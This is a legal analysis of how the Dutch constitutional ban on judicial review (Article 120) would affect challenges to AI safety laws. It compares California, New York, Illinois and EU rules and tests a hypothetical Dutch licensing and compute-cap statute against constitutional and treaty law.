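# Judicial review of AI safety laws and the Dutch ban on testing statutes against the constitution

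## What the Dutch rule says and what AI safety laws require

Article 120 of the Dutch constitution forbids courts to judge whether an Act of Parliament is constitutional. Judges in the United States have had that power for more than two centuries and regularly use it against both state and federal laws. The difference has begun to matter for artificial intelligence (AI), because since 2024 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws that put safety duties on the companies building the most powerful AI models. Some politicians and campaigners want to go further, by requiring licences to release models or limiting the computing power used to build one. If the Dutch parliament passed such a law and a company or university believed it violated the constitution, whether a court could do anything about it would depend on how much Article 120 rules out.

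### Constitutions, statutes and judicial review

A constitution is a country's highest national law. It sets up the organs of the state, divides power between them and usually lists rights that they must respect. It is harder to change than ordinary law. In the Netherlands, both chambers of parliament must pass an amendment, and after an election both must pass it again with two-thirds majorities. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, which in the Netherlands means the government and parliament acting together. Delegated rules rank below statutes, and the government or a single minister makes them under a power given by a statute.

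Judicial review is a court's power to judge whether a law or government decision breaches a higher law and, if it does, to refuse to give it effect. The higher law can be a national constitution, a human-rights treaty or, within the European Union, EU law.

Article 120, the review ban (in Dutch, the *toetsingsverbod*), bars Dutch judges only from reviewing statutes against the national constitution. They may still review a statute against EU law and any directly binding treaty provision, meaning a treaty rule clear enough for a citizen to invoke without a further national law. If the statute fails that test, the judge can disapply it, so that it has no effect in the case at hand but stays on the books. The common shorthand "Dutch courts cannot review statutes" is therefore wrong as a general description.

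The American rule goes back to *Marbury v. Madison*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1803. The outgoing president, John Adams, had appointed William Marbury justice of the peace, but the new secretary of state, James Madison, would not hand over the document that made the appointment effective. Marbury went straight to the Supreme Court under a 1789 statute that, as the Court read it, let him start his case there. Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that Marbury had a right to the document, but held that the constitution did not allow Congress to let this kind of case start in the Supreme Court, and refused to apply the statute. *Constitutional Review by the Judiciary in the Netherlands* summarizes his reasoning as being that a written constitution by its nature implies judicial control. Any American court can now refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with the federal constitution. A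 judge can also suspend a law before the government has fined anyone under it by issuing a preliminary injunction, which stops enforcement while the case runs.

### The text of Article 120 and its origin in 1848

The Dutch rule reads: "De rechter treedt niet in de beoordeling van de grondwettigheid van wetten en verdragen." UN Women's *Constitution of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 1815, as amended to 2023* gives this in English as "The constitutionality of Acts of Parliament and treaties shall not be reviewed by the ..." The Dutch is slightly stronger. Translated word for word, the judge "does not enter into" the assessment, so a court that hears a constitutional challenge to an Act or treaty is not supposed to weigh it at all.

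The ban dates from 1848, when revolutions elsewhere in Europe pushed King William II into accepting a constitution with parliamentary government. Article 115 of that constitution gave the force of law to every bill that the King and both chambers had adopted, and it ended with the sentence "De wetten zijn onschendbaar" (the statutes are inviolable).

Johan Rudolph Thorbecke, who chaired the commission behind the 1848 constitution and is usually credited with it, was the first to attack the clause. The Dutch government's *Wijziging van de Grondwet ter invoering van de rechterlijke bevoegdheid*, the explanatory memorandum to a bill that would lift part of the ban, sets out his objection. Thorbecke argued that the legislature owes its existence and powers to the constitution. If nobody could test its statutes, he reasoned, the legislature would stand above the constitution, which would no longer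 be a basic law, and citizens who sought its protection would be turned away.

The minister who designed the clause, Dirk Donker Curtius, answered that it was meant to put the statute beyond all doubt and to shield it from attack by the executive, the judiciary and local authorities. The country had just moved power from the King to an elected parliament, and "inviolable" was aimed at ministers and town councils as well as judges.

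The argument continued after Thorbecke lost it. In the 1960s a trial draft for a new constitution proposed that courts should not apply a statute where it clashed with the constitution's fundamental rights. A state commission that studied the idea feared that judges would be drawn into politics, but a majority of its members supported it because a general law cannot foresee every individual case. The government rejected the idea because it expected long periods of uncertainty, slower and more burdensome trials, and conflicting rulings from the country's several highest courts on whether the same statute was valid. It also thought that bills were already reviewed enough before they became law.

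The 1983 revision of the constitution therefore kept the rule but changed its wording. The old phrase, which called statutes inviolable, had become misleading because the constitution had let treaties prevail over Dutch statutes since 1953. The new sentence bars judges from testing statutes against one standard, the constitution.

The Netherlands is one of the few constitutional democracies that still bar their courts from testing statutes against the constitution. The Dutch politician and constitutional scholar Pieter Oud could once describe American judicial review as the rarity, since most countries left such questions to their legislatures, but *Prohibition on Constitutional Review by the Judiciary in the Netherlands* points out that the positions have since reversed.

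### What AI safety statutes now require

The models these laws target consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts during training. Whoever has the weights can run the model. Lawmakers measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, and a compute threshold is the number above which legal duties apply. The three American states all chose 10^26 operations, a hundred trillion trillion, and include those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications.

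Computation is only a rough measure of danger, since a small model can be harmful and a large one harmless, but it is practical to administer. California's statute requires a state department to review the definition every year and consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training starts that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. A count of operations does fairly well on both criteria.

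California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The law has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires anyone who trains a model above the threshold to publish a short transparency report when releasing it, covering such matters as intended uses and restrictions (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties fall on companies that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for and respond to dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased weights, and manage the risks of models they use only in-house.

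The framework addresses catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. California requires companies to write their own rules and can fine them for breaking those rules, but it does not set how safe their models have to be. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case.

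California considered stricter rules before SB 53. Newsom vetoed a forerunner, SB 1047, in 2024, according to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* says that earlier proposals would have required a "kill switch" for certain AI systems and audits by outside parties, and that SB 53 includes neither.

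New York's law follows the Californian model closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a covered model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons. The developer also pays a share of the supervising office's costs. The requirement differs from a licence because the office has no say over whether the model is safe enough to release. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

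Illinois added the one duty that California had dropped, an independent safety audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require such audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor has access to unredacted documents and checks whether the company has complied with the statute and with its own framework. The company then publishes a redacted report, but a bad audit does not by itself stop a release.

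The European Union's AI Act goes further, and because it is an EU regulation, it binds developers in the Netherlands without a Dutch statute. Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have additional duties. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and assess and reduce its risks, as the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains.

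For a year, these European duties carried no sanctions. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and require corrective measures. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes these powers and the fines. Under the Act, corrective measures can include restricting a model's sale or taking it off the market. The office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

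In early December 2026 the four laws compare as follows.

| Law | Status | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Adopted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
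| Illinois SB 315 | Adopted; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

None of the four laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model or limits how much computation a training run may use. The EU comes closest because it can pull a model from the market, but it can do so only after the model's release and one model at a time. Release licences and compute caps have so far remained proposals on both sides of the Atlantic. In 2023, the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing scheme for advanced models. That year, an open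 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a halt if the laboratories would not agree.

The American laws SB 53 and the RAISE Act both contain a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the statute in force if a court invalidates one part. These clauses also show that the drafters anticipated judicial review. A Dutch drafter concerned only with the Dutch constitution would not need such a clause, because Dutch courts may not test statutes against the constitution.

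### The example Act

No Dutch statute licenses the release of AI models or caps computation, so this report uses an invented statute with five clauses, the example Act, to examine the questions that Article 120 raises.

- Clause A: nobody may publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without a licence from the minister.
- Clause B: no training run may use more computation than a maximum that the Act lays down.
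- Clause C: developers of models above the threshold in clause A must publish a safety framework.
- Clause D: the minister may change the thresholds in the Act.
- Clause E: anyone who breaks the other clauses risks a fine.

Clauses C and E follow existing laws and would add little for a company that already complies with SB 53. Clause A has no counterpart in the four laws. It requires a company or research group to get a licence before publishing a model's weights for anyone to download and run. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model does not need a licence. Lawyers call a rule that requires permission before publication a prior restraint, and courts in many countries treat such rules with particular suspicion. Much of the case against clause A depends on whether a file of model weights counts as a publication in that sense, which is disputed.

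Clause B instead limits training runs, whether or not anyone publishes the result. It makes no exception for universities or hospitals, so it burdens research as well as business. The maximum must be above 10^26 operations, because otherwise no model trained in the Netherlands could reach the licensing stage in clause A.

Clause D moves a political choice from parliament to the minister. The California department that reviews the definitions each year can only recommend changes to the legislature, which must pass a new law to change the threshold. The European Commission can adjust the EU threshold itself. The Dutch minister in the example Act could likewise lower the licence threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 operations without a vote in parliament, which would cover far smaller models. The new threshold would then be in a delegated rule, which is not covered by the words "statutes and treaties"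 in Article 120.

Clause E makes the other clauses enforceable, and it also gives their opponents a way to challenge them in court. A developer can contest a fine or the minister's refusal of a licence before a judge. The developer could argue that the clause behind the decision should never have become law, and the judge would first have to decide which versions of that argument a Dutch court may hear.

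## What the Dutch ban covers and what falls outside it

If the minister fines a developer under clause E of the example Act, a Dutch court can hear the developer's complaint that the fine is too high or that the minister set the compute threshold carelessly. But Article 120 stops the court from ruling on whether the constitution forbids parliament from requiring a licence to publish model weights.

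The article bars courts from testing statutes and treaties against the constitution. The Dutch government concludes, in the memorandum to its bill to lift part of the ban, that courts may in principle test everything else the state does. Ministerial regulations and municipal bylaws bind citizens as much as statutes do, but the ban does not cover them, as the politician Pieter Omtzigt noted in a paper for the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

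The usual justification for the ban is democratic. Van Ettekoven is from the judicial division of the Council of State, which is the highest general administrative court and is separate from the division that advises on bills. He told a parliamentary inquiry in October 2023 that the ban was typically Dutch and that the makers of the constitution wanted judges to show restraint towards laws with democratic legitimacy (Tweede Kamer, 2023).

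The ban also covers treaties, though this changes little because they already rank above the Dutch constitution. If the Netherlands joined an international agreement that capped AI training runs, for example, no Dutch court could test that agreement against the constitution.

### Whether parliament followed the rules

The constitution also prescribes how parliament must make a statute. A litigant could therefore argue that a bill that had skipped a step never became a statute, so the ban did not protect it. Van den Bergh, a professor and former member of parliament, made this argument in the Supreme Court in 1961. The General Old Age Pensions Act had automatically reduced another pension he received, and he claimed that the Act had no legal force because the legislature had not followed the constitution's rules for making it.

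The court would not review whether the statute had been made by the procedure the constitution requires. Van den Heuvel (2018) quotes its reasoning in *Duidelijkheid van fiscale wetgeving*, a dissertation on the clarity of tax law. The court reasoned that the makers of the constitution had left it to the legislature alone to decide which constitutional provisions it had to observe in making statutes, and how to interpret them. It saw no reason to treat procedure differently from content, because both questions depend on how the legislature read the constitution.

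The government followed this reasoning in its notes to the 1983 revision. If the documents show that parliament regards a bill as adopted, the judge must respect that.

The ban rules out objections to how the example Act was made. The constitution normally requires the government to consult the Council of State about a bill. If a cabinet skipped that step in its hurry to respond to an AI accident, and parliament passed the Act anyway, a developer could not challenge the Act in court on that ground.

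### Unwritten principles and the Charter for the Kingdom

After the 1983 rewording, some scholars thought that courts could test statutes against norms outside the constitution, because the new text mentioned only "constitutionality". Those norms include unwritten principles, such as legal certainty and proportionality, which make up much of Dutch law.

A students' union sued the state over the Harmonisatiewet, an Act of 7 July 1988 that raised tuition fees for one group of students and restricted their student finance. The union argued that the Act violated legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to rely on the law when they make their plans.

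It also relied on the Charter for the Kingdom, which binds the Netherlands, Aruba, Curaçao and Sint Maarten and ranks above the Dutch constitution. Article 43 of the Charter requires each country to secure fundamental rights, legal certainty and good government. According to *Toetsing art. 43 Statuut* (2022), the district court in The Hague accepted the Charter argument, and the case then went to the Supreme Court without passing through a court of appeal.

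On 14 April 1989 the Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It agreed with the students that the Act conflicted with their legitimate expectations, and therefore with legal certainty, but held that Article 120 gave it no power to act on this.

The court based its reading on the parliamentary history of the 1983 revision. The government had conceded that the new wording did not literally exclude testing against fundamental principles, but insisted that the purpose of the old inviolability rule remained. Parliament had not seriously contradicted it. The court's adviser, Advocate General Mok, added that it would be odd if a judge could test a statute against a principle only as long as that principle was not written into the constitution.

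The legal scholar F.H. van der Burg objected that the ruling let the government's own statements settle the meaning of a constitution that exists to bind the government. Van den Heuvel replies that the court would probably have reached the same result from the rule's history and purpose, since the older text simply called statutes inviolable. This reply is convincing about the ban's purpose, but it is still odd that the government had admitted its text was narrower than it intended.

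The court gave a historical reason for its position on the Charter, although some authors complained that it gave none. When the Charter came into being, Dutch judges could not test statutes against the constitution or fundamental principles, and the court regarded this limit as essential to their traditional place in the state.

A Dutch court may find a statute unjust but must still apply it. Van den Heuvel, following earlier research, argues that Article 120 does not forbid a judge to examine whether a statute is constitutional, as long as the answer has no legal consequences. In practice, Dutch judges mostly treat the ban as a reason to avoid the question. An older statute, the General Provisions Act, also forbids them to judge a statute's inherent value or fairness.

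The *Harmonisatiewet* ruling bars the arguments that an AI developer would probably try first. A hospital group might sign a contract for computing capacity a month before parliament adopts the cap on training runs in clause B. Like the students, it could complain that the state changed the rules after it had committed itself. But it could not challenge the cap for violating legal certainty or for being out of proportion to the danger of medical models.

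### Circumstances that parliament did not foresee

The Supreme Court allows one exception based on unwritten principles, which it began to develop in the 1970s and confirmed in the *Harmonisatiewet* ruling itself. A court may depart from a statutory provision in a particular case if there are special circumstances that the legislature did not fully take into account, and if those circumstances make applying the provision conflict so strongly with legal principles or other unwritten law that the court cannot apply it.

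Lawyers call this *contra legem* ("against the law") application, although it is meant to respect the legislature. The judge assumes that parliament did not have this case in mind and would not have wanted this result, rather than declaring the provision wrong.

The condition about foresight matters most, as the judicial division of the Council of State showed on 1 March 2023. The Childcare Act allows parents to receive childcare benefit for at most three months before the month in which they apply. A woman who had applied too late asked the court to set that limit aside as disproportionate.

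Her case came after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the state's hard line on benefits harmed thousands of families. The division heard the case in a grand chamber, the larger panel it uses for important questions. Rechtspraak's *Jurisprudentienieuwsbrief Bestuursrecht* (2023), a case-law newsletter from the Dutch judiciary, reprints the main reasoning.

The judges found that the text of the limit was clear and left the benefits office no choice. The General Administrative Law Act requires authorities to weigh the interests at stake, except where a legal rule restricts that weighing, as a mandatory time limit does. Article 120 also prevented the judges from testing the limit itself against the principle of proportionality. They knew that the government and parliament were reconsidering the ban, and they did not think it right to interfere in that debate by reading the article differently.

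That left the exception for unforeseen circumstances. An advocate general, G. Snijders, had advised the court to apply it, but the court declined. The judges reasoned that a mandatory deadline by its nature takes away the rights of people who miss it, even if this hurts them financially, and that the legislature must have known this. They concluded that Parliament had foreseen and intended what happened to the woman, and did not consider whether the result was disproportionate.

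Nine months earlier, on 25 May 2022, a lower court, the district court of Oost-Brabant, had left a mandatory provision of the act on income-related benefits unapplied because the legislature had not foreseen the claimant's specific circumstances (annotated in Becker 2024). So the exception can succeed, but the grand chamber's reasoning makes it hard to use against a rule whose harshness is plain from its text.

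Clauses A and B are rules of that kind. Legislators who vote for them know that a licence requirement will delay publication, cost applicants money and lead to some refusals, and that a cap on training runs will prevent some research. A developer who complains of these effects is therefore objecting to parliament's own choice.

Whether a hospital could call its situation unforeseen would depend largely on the explanatory documents. If the government's memorandum explained why clause B does not exempt hospitals, a hospital could hardly make that argument. If the memorandum did not mention hospitals, the hospital could make the argument, but it would still have to show that the cap affects it exceptionally severely.

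Clause D makes it harder to argue that parliament was bound to overlook things in a field like AI, where a threshold that catches only a handful of models today may catch ordinary ones a few years later. By letting the minister change the thresholds, parliament showed that it expected them to go out of date, and a judge could conclude that it had entrusted the problem to the minister.

A better candidate is an event that defeats the purpose of the rule. For example, someone abroad may already have put a model's weights online for anyone to copy when a Dutch university wants to host the same file for its students. A licence procedure would then protect nobody. The state could still answer that lawmakers know files leak and may have wanted to limit the number of copies anyway.

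### Rules made by ministers

The ban does not protect delegated rules. The leading 1986 case concerned an order by the state secretary for agriculture on spraying pesticides from aircraft, which set a distance of 50 metres from places such as schools, hospitals and homes for the elderly. Two associations representing the aircraft operators asked the courts to suspend the order, arguing that it conflicted with unwritten principles.

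The Supreme Court held that a judge may declare such a rule non-binding if it is arbitrary. The test is whether the authority could reasonably have arrived at the rule, given the interests it knew or should have known about at the time. Advocate General Mok urged great restraint, so that judges would not take the place of the rule-maker.

Courts may also test delegated rules against the constitution. In the method the Dutch government describes for fundamental rights, the judge first establishes whether a rule restricts the right, and then whether the state met the constitution's conditions for restricting it. Those conditions mostly concern who may impose the restriction. Some articles allow limits "by or pursuant to" a statute, which lets parliament delegate the power to a minister, while others reserve it to parliament.

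A developer can challenge a regulation without a separate lawsuit. In an appeal against a fine or another decision, the administrative judge can review the regulation behind the decision and decline to apply it if it conflicts with higher law.

Courts cannot review whether the constitution allows a statute to grant the power to make delegated rules. In 1992 a taxpayer objected that the Fertilisers Act let the executive settle essential elements of a levy, although Article 104 of the constitution deals with taxation by statute. The Supreme Court held that it could not decide the question, because doing so would mean testing a statute against the constitution. A court therefore could not consider an argument that clause D gives the minister more power than the constitution allows.

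A judge can still decide how far a power granted by statute extends. In 1973 the Supreme Court stopped the addition of fluoride to Amsterdam's drinking water because the legislation on water supply did not expressly permit such a drastic measure. The court declined to read a far-reaching power into general words, so it did not have to test the statute against any higher law.

A court could treat clause D the same way. The clause allows the minister to change "thresholds", whereas clause B sets a "maximum". If the minister lowered the maximum so far that most university training runs became illegal, a court could hold that clause D had never covered clause B. A court could also read an unclear statute in the way that best fits the constitution, presuming that parliament meant to respect it. This does not help where the text is clear, and the *Childcare Act* ruling shows how readily Dutch judges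 accept a clear text.

### Individual decisions and proportionality

The General Administrative Law Act forbids authorities from making decisions whose harm is out of proportion to their purpose. For years, Dutch judges applied this rule cautiously. On 2 February 2022, the Council of State's judicial division set out a fuller test in a case about a home in Harderwijk that had been closed over drugs.

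A judge may now have to consider whether the decision is suitable for achieving its aim, whether a less drastic measure would have been enough, and whether the result is fair to the person concerned. How closely the judge looks depends on the interests at stake and how deeply the decision affects them.

The ruling covers only decisions in which the authority has a policy choice, according to VBK's *Raad van State formuleert beoordelingskader voor toetsing van besluiten aan het evenredigheidsbeginsel* (2022), a law-firm briefing. This limit matters for licensing laws. The ruling did not settle what a judge should do when a statute dictates the decision. The *Childcare Act* ruling settled that question a year later in the state's favour. The Dutch government has since proposed changing the General Administrative Law Act so that judges can test such decisions too, as a last resort.

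Fines are an exception in the citizen's favour, because the administrative judge always reviews them in full, whether or not the authority had any choice, according to a chart by the law firm Stibbe. Even when a legal rule fixes the amount, the authority must impose a lower fine if the offender shows that special circumstances make that amount too high.

### The example Act clause by clause

The table gives the position under purely Dutch law, leaving aside treaties and EU law.

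| What the developer attacks | May a Dutch court test it? |
|---|---|
| The licence requirement in clause A | No, apart from the exception for unforeseen circumstances |
| The refusal of a particular licence | Yes, for proportionality, if the Act leaves the minister a choice |
| The cap on training runs in clause B | No, apart from the same exception |
| The duty to publish a safety framework in clause C | No, apart from the same exception |
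| The minister's power in clause D | No, although the court decides how far it extends |
| A new threshold that the minister sets under clause D | Yes, against the constitution, unwritten principles and the Act itself |
| A fine under clause E | Yes, in full |

Whether the Harderwijk test applies to a refusal depends on how the statute is drafted. Clause A does not state when the minister must grant a licence, so the minister has a choice and the test applies. A university could argue that the minister should have granted the licence with conditions, such as giving the weights only to registered researchers, instead of refusing it.

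Parliament could rule out this argument by adding that the minister "shall refuse" a licence for any model that gives substantial help with making a biological weapon. The judge could still check whether the model gives such help, because that is a question of fact. But if it does, the judge could not consider whether a refusal was too harsh for this university.

Even a complete win against a licence refusal has a limited effect. The university gets its licence, or a new decision, and must apply again for its next model. A developer who successfully challenges a fine may pay less but still needs a licence.

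A developer cannot avoid the ban by challenging the fine instead of the clause. If clause A requires a licence and the developer published without one, the judge can find the fine unconstitutional only by finding the licence requirement unconstitutional. Article 120 forbids that, however the developer words the claim.

### Clause A and the constitution's ban on censorship

The constitutional argument that the court is barred from hearing could be strong. Article 7 of the Dutch constitution protects the freedom to publish, and the government's *Brief van de ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en voor Rechtsbescherming* (2024), a letter to parliament, reproduces it in full. Under the article's first paragraph, nobody needs prior permission to publish "thoughts or feelings" through the printing press, subject to everyone's responsibility under the law. The third paragraph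 covers most other means of publication, but bars only permission requirements imposed "because of the content". The article does not cover commercial advertising.

The rule is unusually strict because parliament may not require people to get permission before they publish. It may still make a publication punishable afterwards, and a newspaper can be taken to court for libel. The right to privacy in Article 10, by contrast, is subject to any restrictions that parliament sets or allows others to set.

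Human-rights treaties also protect free expression, but the Dutch government states that they contain no equivalent of this censorship ban, and cites the ban as an example of the constitution giving citizens more than treaties do. A developer who can invoke only treaties against clause A therefore cannot rely on the one provision that rules out a prior-permission requirement however good the state's reasons for it.

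It is unclear whether Article 7 covers model weights. Posting weights on a website is publication by means other than print, so the third paragraph would apply. The developer would have to persuade a court that a file of numbers expresses thoughts or feelings.

There are some reasons to protect model weights as expression. Researchers publish weights to share their findings, and other researchers study them to learn how a model works. Mathematics and software are also hard for most people to read, and it would be strange if a text lost protection because only a specialist or a machine could understand it. A developer's choices about what a model should refuse, or how it should discuss politics, also affect the weights.

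The state would answer that the weights don't express anyone's thoughts, because an automatic training process set these billions of numbers and people download them to run a program. On that view, weights resemble a machine part more than a pamphlet. The scientific article that accompanies a model clearly expresses thoughts, but clause A leaves the developer free to publish it.

For weights on their own, the state probably has the stronger argument, because the developer cannot point to a thought that any particular weight conveys. The state's position is weaker if the licence is used to control what the model tells its users. In that case, the words "because of the content" become relevant.

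Clause A applies to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the model can do, so the state could argue that the licence requirement is unrelated to content. But the minister would need some ground for granting or refusing licences, and the obvious one is what people could get from the model. Refusing a licence because a model explains how to grow a dangerous virus looks like a decision about content, while refusing one because a model can break into computer systems on its own looks more like product safety.

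Dutch courts do not appear to have ruled on whether model weights fall under Article 7, and the review ban will probably keep the question unsettled. As long as the licence requirement is in a statute, a judge has no reason to interpret Article 7 in a case about it, so no case law can develop. If weights do not count as thoughts or feelings, developers lose nothing on this point through the ban, but they have no way to find out.

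### Thresholds in a statute or in a ministerial regulation

A court could test the licence requirement against Article 7 if a minister introduced it by regulation. Parliament might, for example, pass a short Act under which the minister "may make rules on the publication of model weights", and the minister might then use that power to require a licence. The burden on developers would be the same as under clause A. The minister would have difficulty defending the requirement if weights counted as thoughts or feelings, since Article 7 does not allow even parliament to require permission because of content.

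On the day of the *Childcare Act* ruling, the Council of State's judicial division showed how much it matters which type of document contains a rule. A school board had applied too late for extra funding to teach newly arrived asylum seekers and other foreign children. The deadline was worded as firmly as the one for childcare benefit, but it was set in a ministerial regulation.

According to Rechtspraak, the judges found no excuse for the delay and agreed that the regulation required the minister to reject the application. They then asked whether the rejection was proportionate. The national budget had already allowed for the money, and the minister admitted at the hearing that moving the €135,000 to the next year would cause no great problem. But the school board was clearly at fault, so full payment would not have been proportionate either, and the court awarded it half.

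The court did no such weighing for the woman who had applied late for childcare benefit. Her circumstances differed from the school board's in many ways, but the court did not consider them because parliament had set her deadline in an Act.

A compute threshold works the same way. If the minister used clause D to lower the licence threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 operations, a university that had trained a model with 5 × 10^24 operations would need a licence to publish the weights. The university could ask a judge to review whether clause D allowed a hundredfold reduction and whether the minister had considered the effect on universities. If the judge declared the regulation non-binding, the threshold in the Act would apply again, and the university could publish the weights without a licence.

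A company with a model of 3 × 10^26 operations would gain nothing from the same lawsuit, because its model also exceeds the figure parliament chose. If parliament had written 10^24 into the Act from the start, the university could not have made these arguments.

This difference follows from the reason for the ban. Both chambers debate a statute in public and vote on it, while a minister can sign a regulation without a parliamentary debate or vote, so judges have reason to examine the regulation more closely. But the Supreme Court observed in 1989 that the executive had gained so much influence over legislation that parliament's involvement was no longer automatically a sufficient safeguard. Civil servants would probably supply the number whether it appeared in a statute or a regulation, and members of parliament are not obviously better placed than a minister to judge whether 10^24 or 10^26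 is right.

This weakness grows over time. A threshold that parliament debated thoroughly in one year may cover quite different models three years later, once training has become cheaper. Courts still cannot test the threshold against the constitution, even if the reasons for it have disappeared, and only a new Act can change it. If the threshold is in a regulation instead, the minister can correct it more easily, but a judge can also set it aside more easily.

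The greater exposure should be a limited risk for a careful minister. Under the 1986 standard, the judge asks whether the minister could reasonably have arrived at the rule, and does not choose a better number. A minister who consulted universities, explained what models of that size can do and gave existing projects time to adapt would have a good chance of winning, unlike one who copied a figure from abroad without explanation.

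Parliament can also set a range in an Act and leave the exact figure to the minister, for example a licence threshold between 10^25 and 10^27 operations. No court could then test the range against the Dutch constitution or unwritten principles, but the minister would have to be able to defend the figure chosen.

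## Testing a statute against human-rights treaties

The hospital group that signed a contract for computing capacity just before the cap on training runs cannot rely on legal certainty in a Dutch court, but it can argue that the cap destroys the value of property it had good reason to count on. The right to property is in a human-rights treaty as well as in the constitution, and a judge hearing a claim under the treaty has to examine the Act itself.

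### Articles 93 and 94

Under Article 93 of the Dutch constitution, treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone become binding once the government publishes them. Under Article 94, Dutch legal provisions, including statutes, "are not applied if their application is incompatible" with such treaty provisions (English version in ITCILO's *Constitution of the Netherlands*).

In the early 1950s the government wanted to let the courts work out the relation between treaties and statutes over time. The lower house disagreed and adopted the amendment that produced the 1953 rule, which gave judges this power. According to *On Democratic Concerns and Legal Traditions* (van Leeuwen, 2012), this reform and the early steps of European integration influenced each other.

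In 1956 a second amendment limited the power to test statutes against treaties to provisions that are "binding on everyone". According to the Dutch government's memorandum, ministers at the time distinguished treaties that courts can apply directly from agreements addressed only to the legislature or the executive. They reasoned that a judge who carried out an agreement of the second kind, bypassing the Crown and parliament, would be exceeding the judicial role.

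Parliament approves treaties, and a treaty that conflicts with the constitution needs two-thirds of the votes cast in each chamber, under an article reproduced in the *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice* (2012). This partly answers the objection that treaty review lets judges overrule elected politicians, since the politicians accepted the treaty first. But the Netherlands ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 1954, and judges have since read much into it that nobody voted on.

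Whether a treaty provision binds everyone depends mainly on how precise it is. In 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court considered an exemption from the smoking ban for small cafés without staff. A non-smokers' organisation relied on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which requires effective protection against smoke in indoor public places. The state replied that the treaty left the choice of measures to governments. The court held that this did not matter, because the required result was clear enough for a judge to apply, and that the exemption therefore had no binding force.

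An AI treaty would have to meet the same standard. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI mostly requires each country to "adopt or maintain measures" on subjects such as transparency and oversight. A Dutch judge would probably find most of these duties too open-ended to apply against a statute. A treaty that prohibited training runs above a stated number of operations would be precise enough. Someone with an interest in enforcing that limit could use it to challenge a Dutch statute that allowed larger runs.

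### The tests for private life, free expression and property

Most treaty challenges to Dutch statutes rely on the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a 46-country organization separate from the European Union. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has the final say on the Convention's meaning, and Dutch courts follow its interpretation.

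Article 8 protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. Article 10 protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information and ideas. Each article states the right in its first paragraph and the conditions for restricting it in its second. A judge first asks whether the state has interfered with the right. If so, the interference must have a basis in law that is accessible and clear enough for people to adjust their behaviour to it. It must also serve one of the listed aims, which include national security, public safety and the prevention of crime.

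The hardest condition to meet is usually the last one, that the interference is "necessary in a democratic society". The state has to show that there is a pressing social need, that the burden is reasonably proportionate to the aim, and that no milder measure would work as well.

The test for property rights is looser. Article 1 of the First Protocol to the Convention protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions but lets states regulate their use in the general interest. GAVC Law's *Dutch court denies RWE, Uniper damages for coal phase out* (2022) translates the steps that Dutch judges take. They ask whether the claimant has a possession and whether the state has taken it away or regulated its use. They then check that the measure has a basis in law, serves the general interest, and strikes a "fair balance" between that interest and the owner's right. There is no fair balance if the owner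 bears an individual and excessive burden.

The two kinds of test also differ in who has to prove what, as the court of appeal in The Hague explained in the coal case discussed below (Gerechtshof Den Haag (2025)). Under articles with a second paragraph, such as 8 and 10, the claimant proves the interference and the government then has to justify it. Under the property article, the claimant must also prove the facts that make the burden unfair. A developer who can frame a complaint as one about free expression therefore has less to prove than one who can only point to financial loss.

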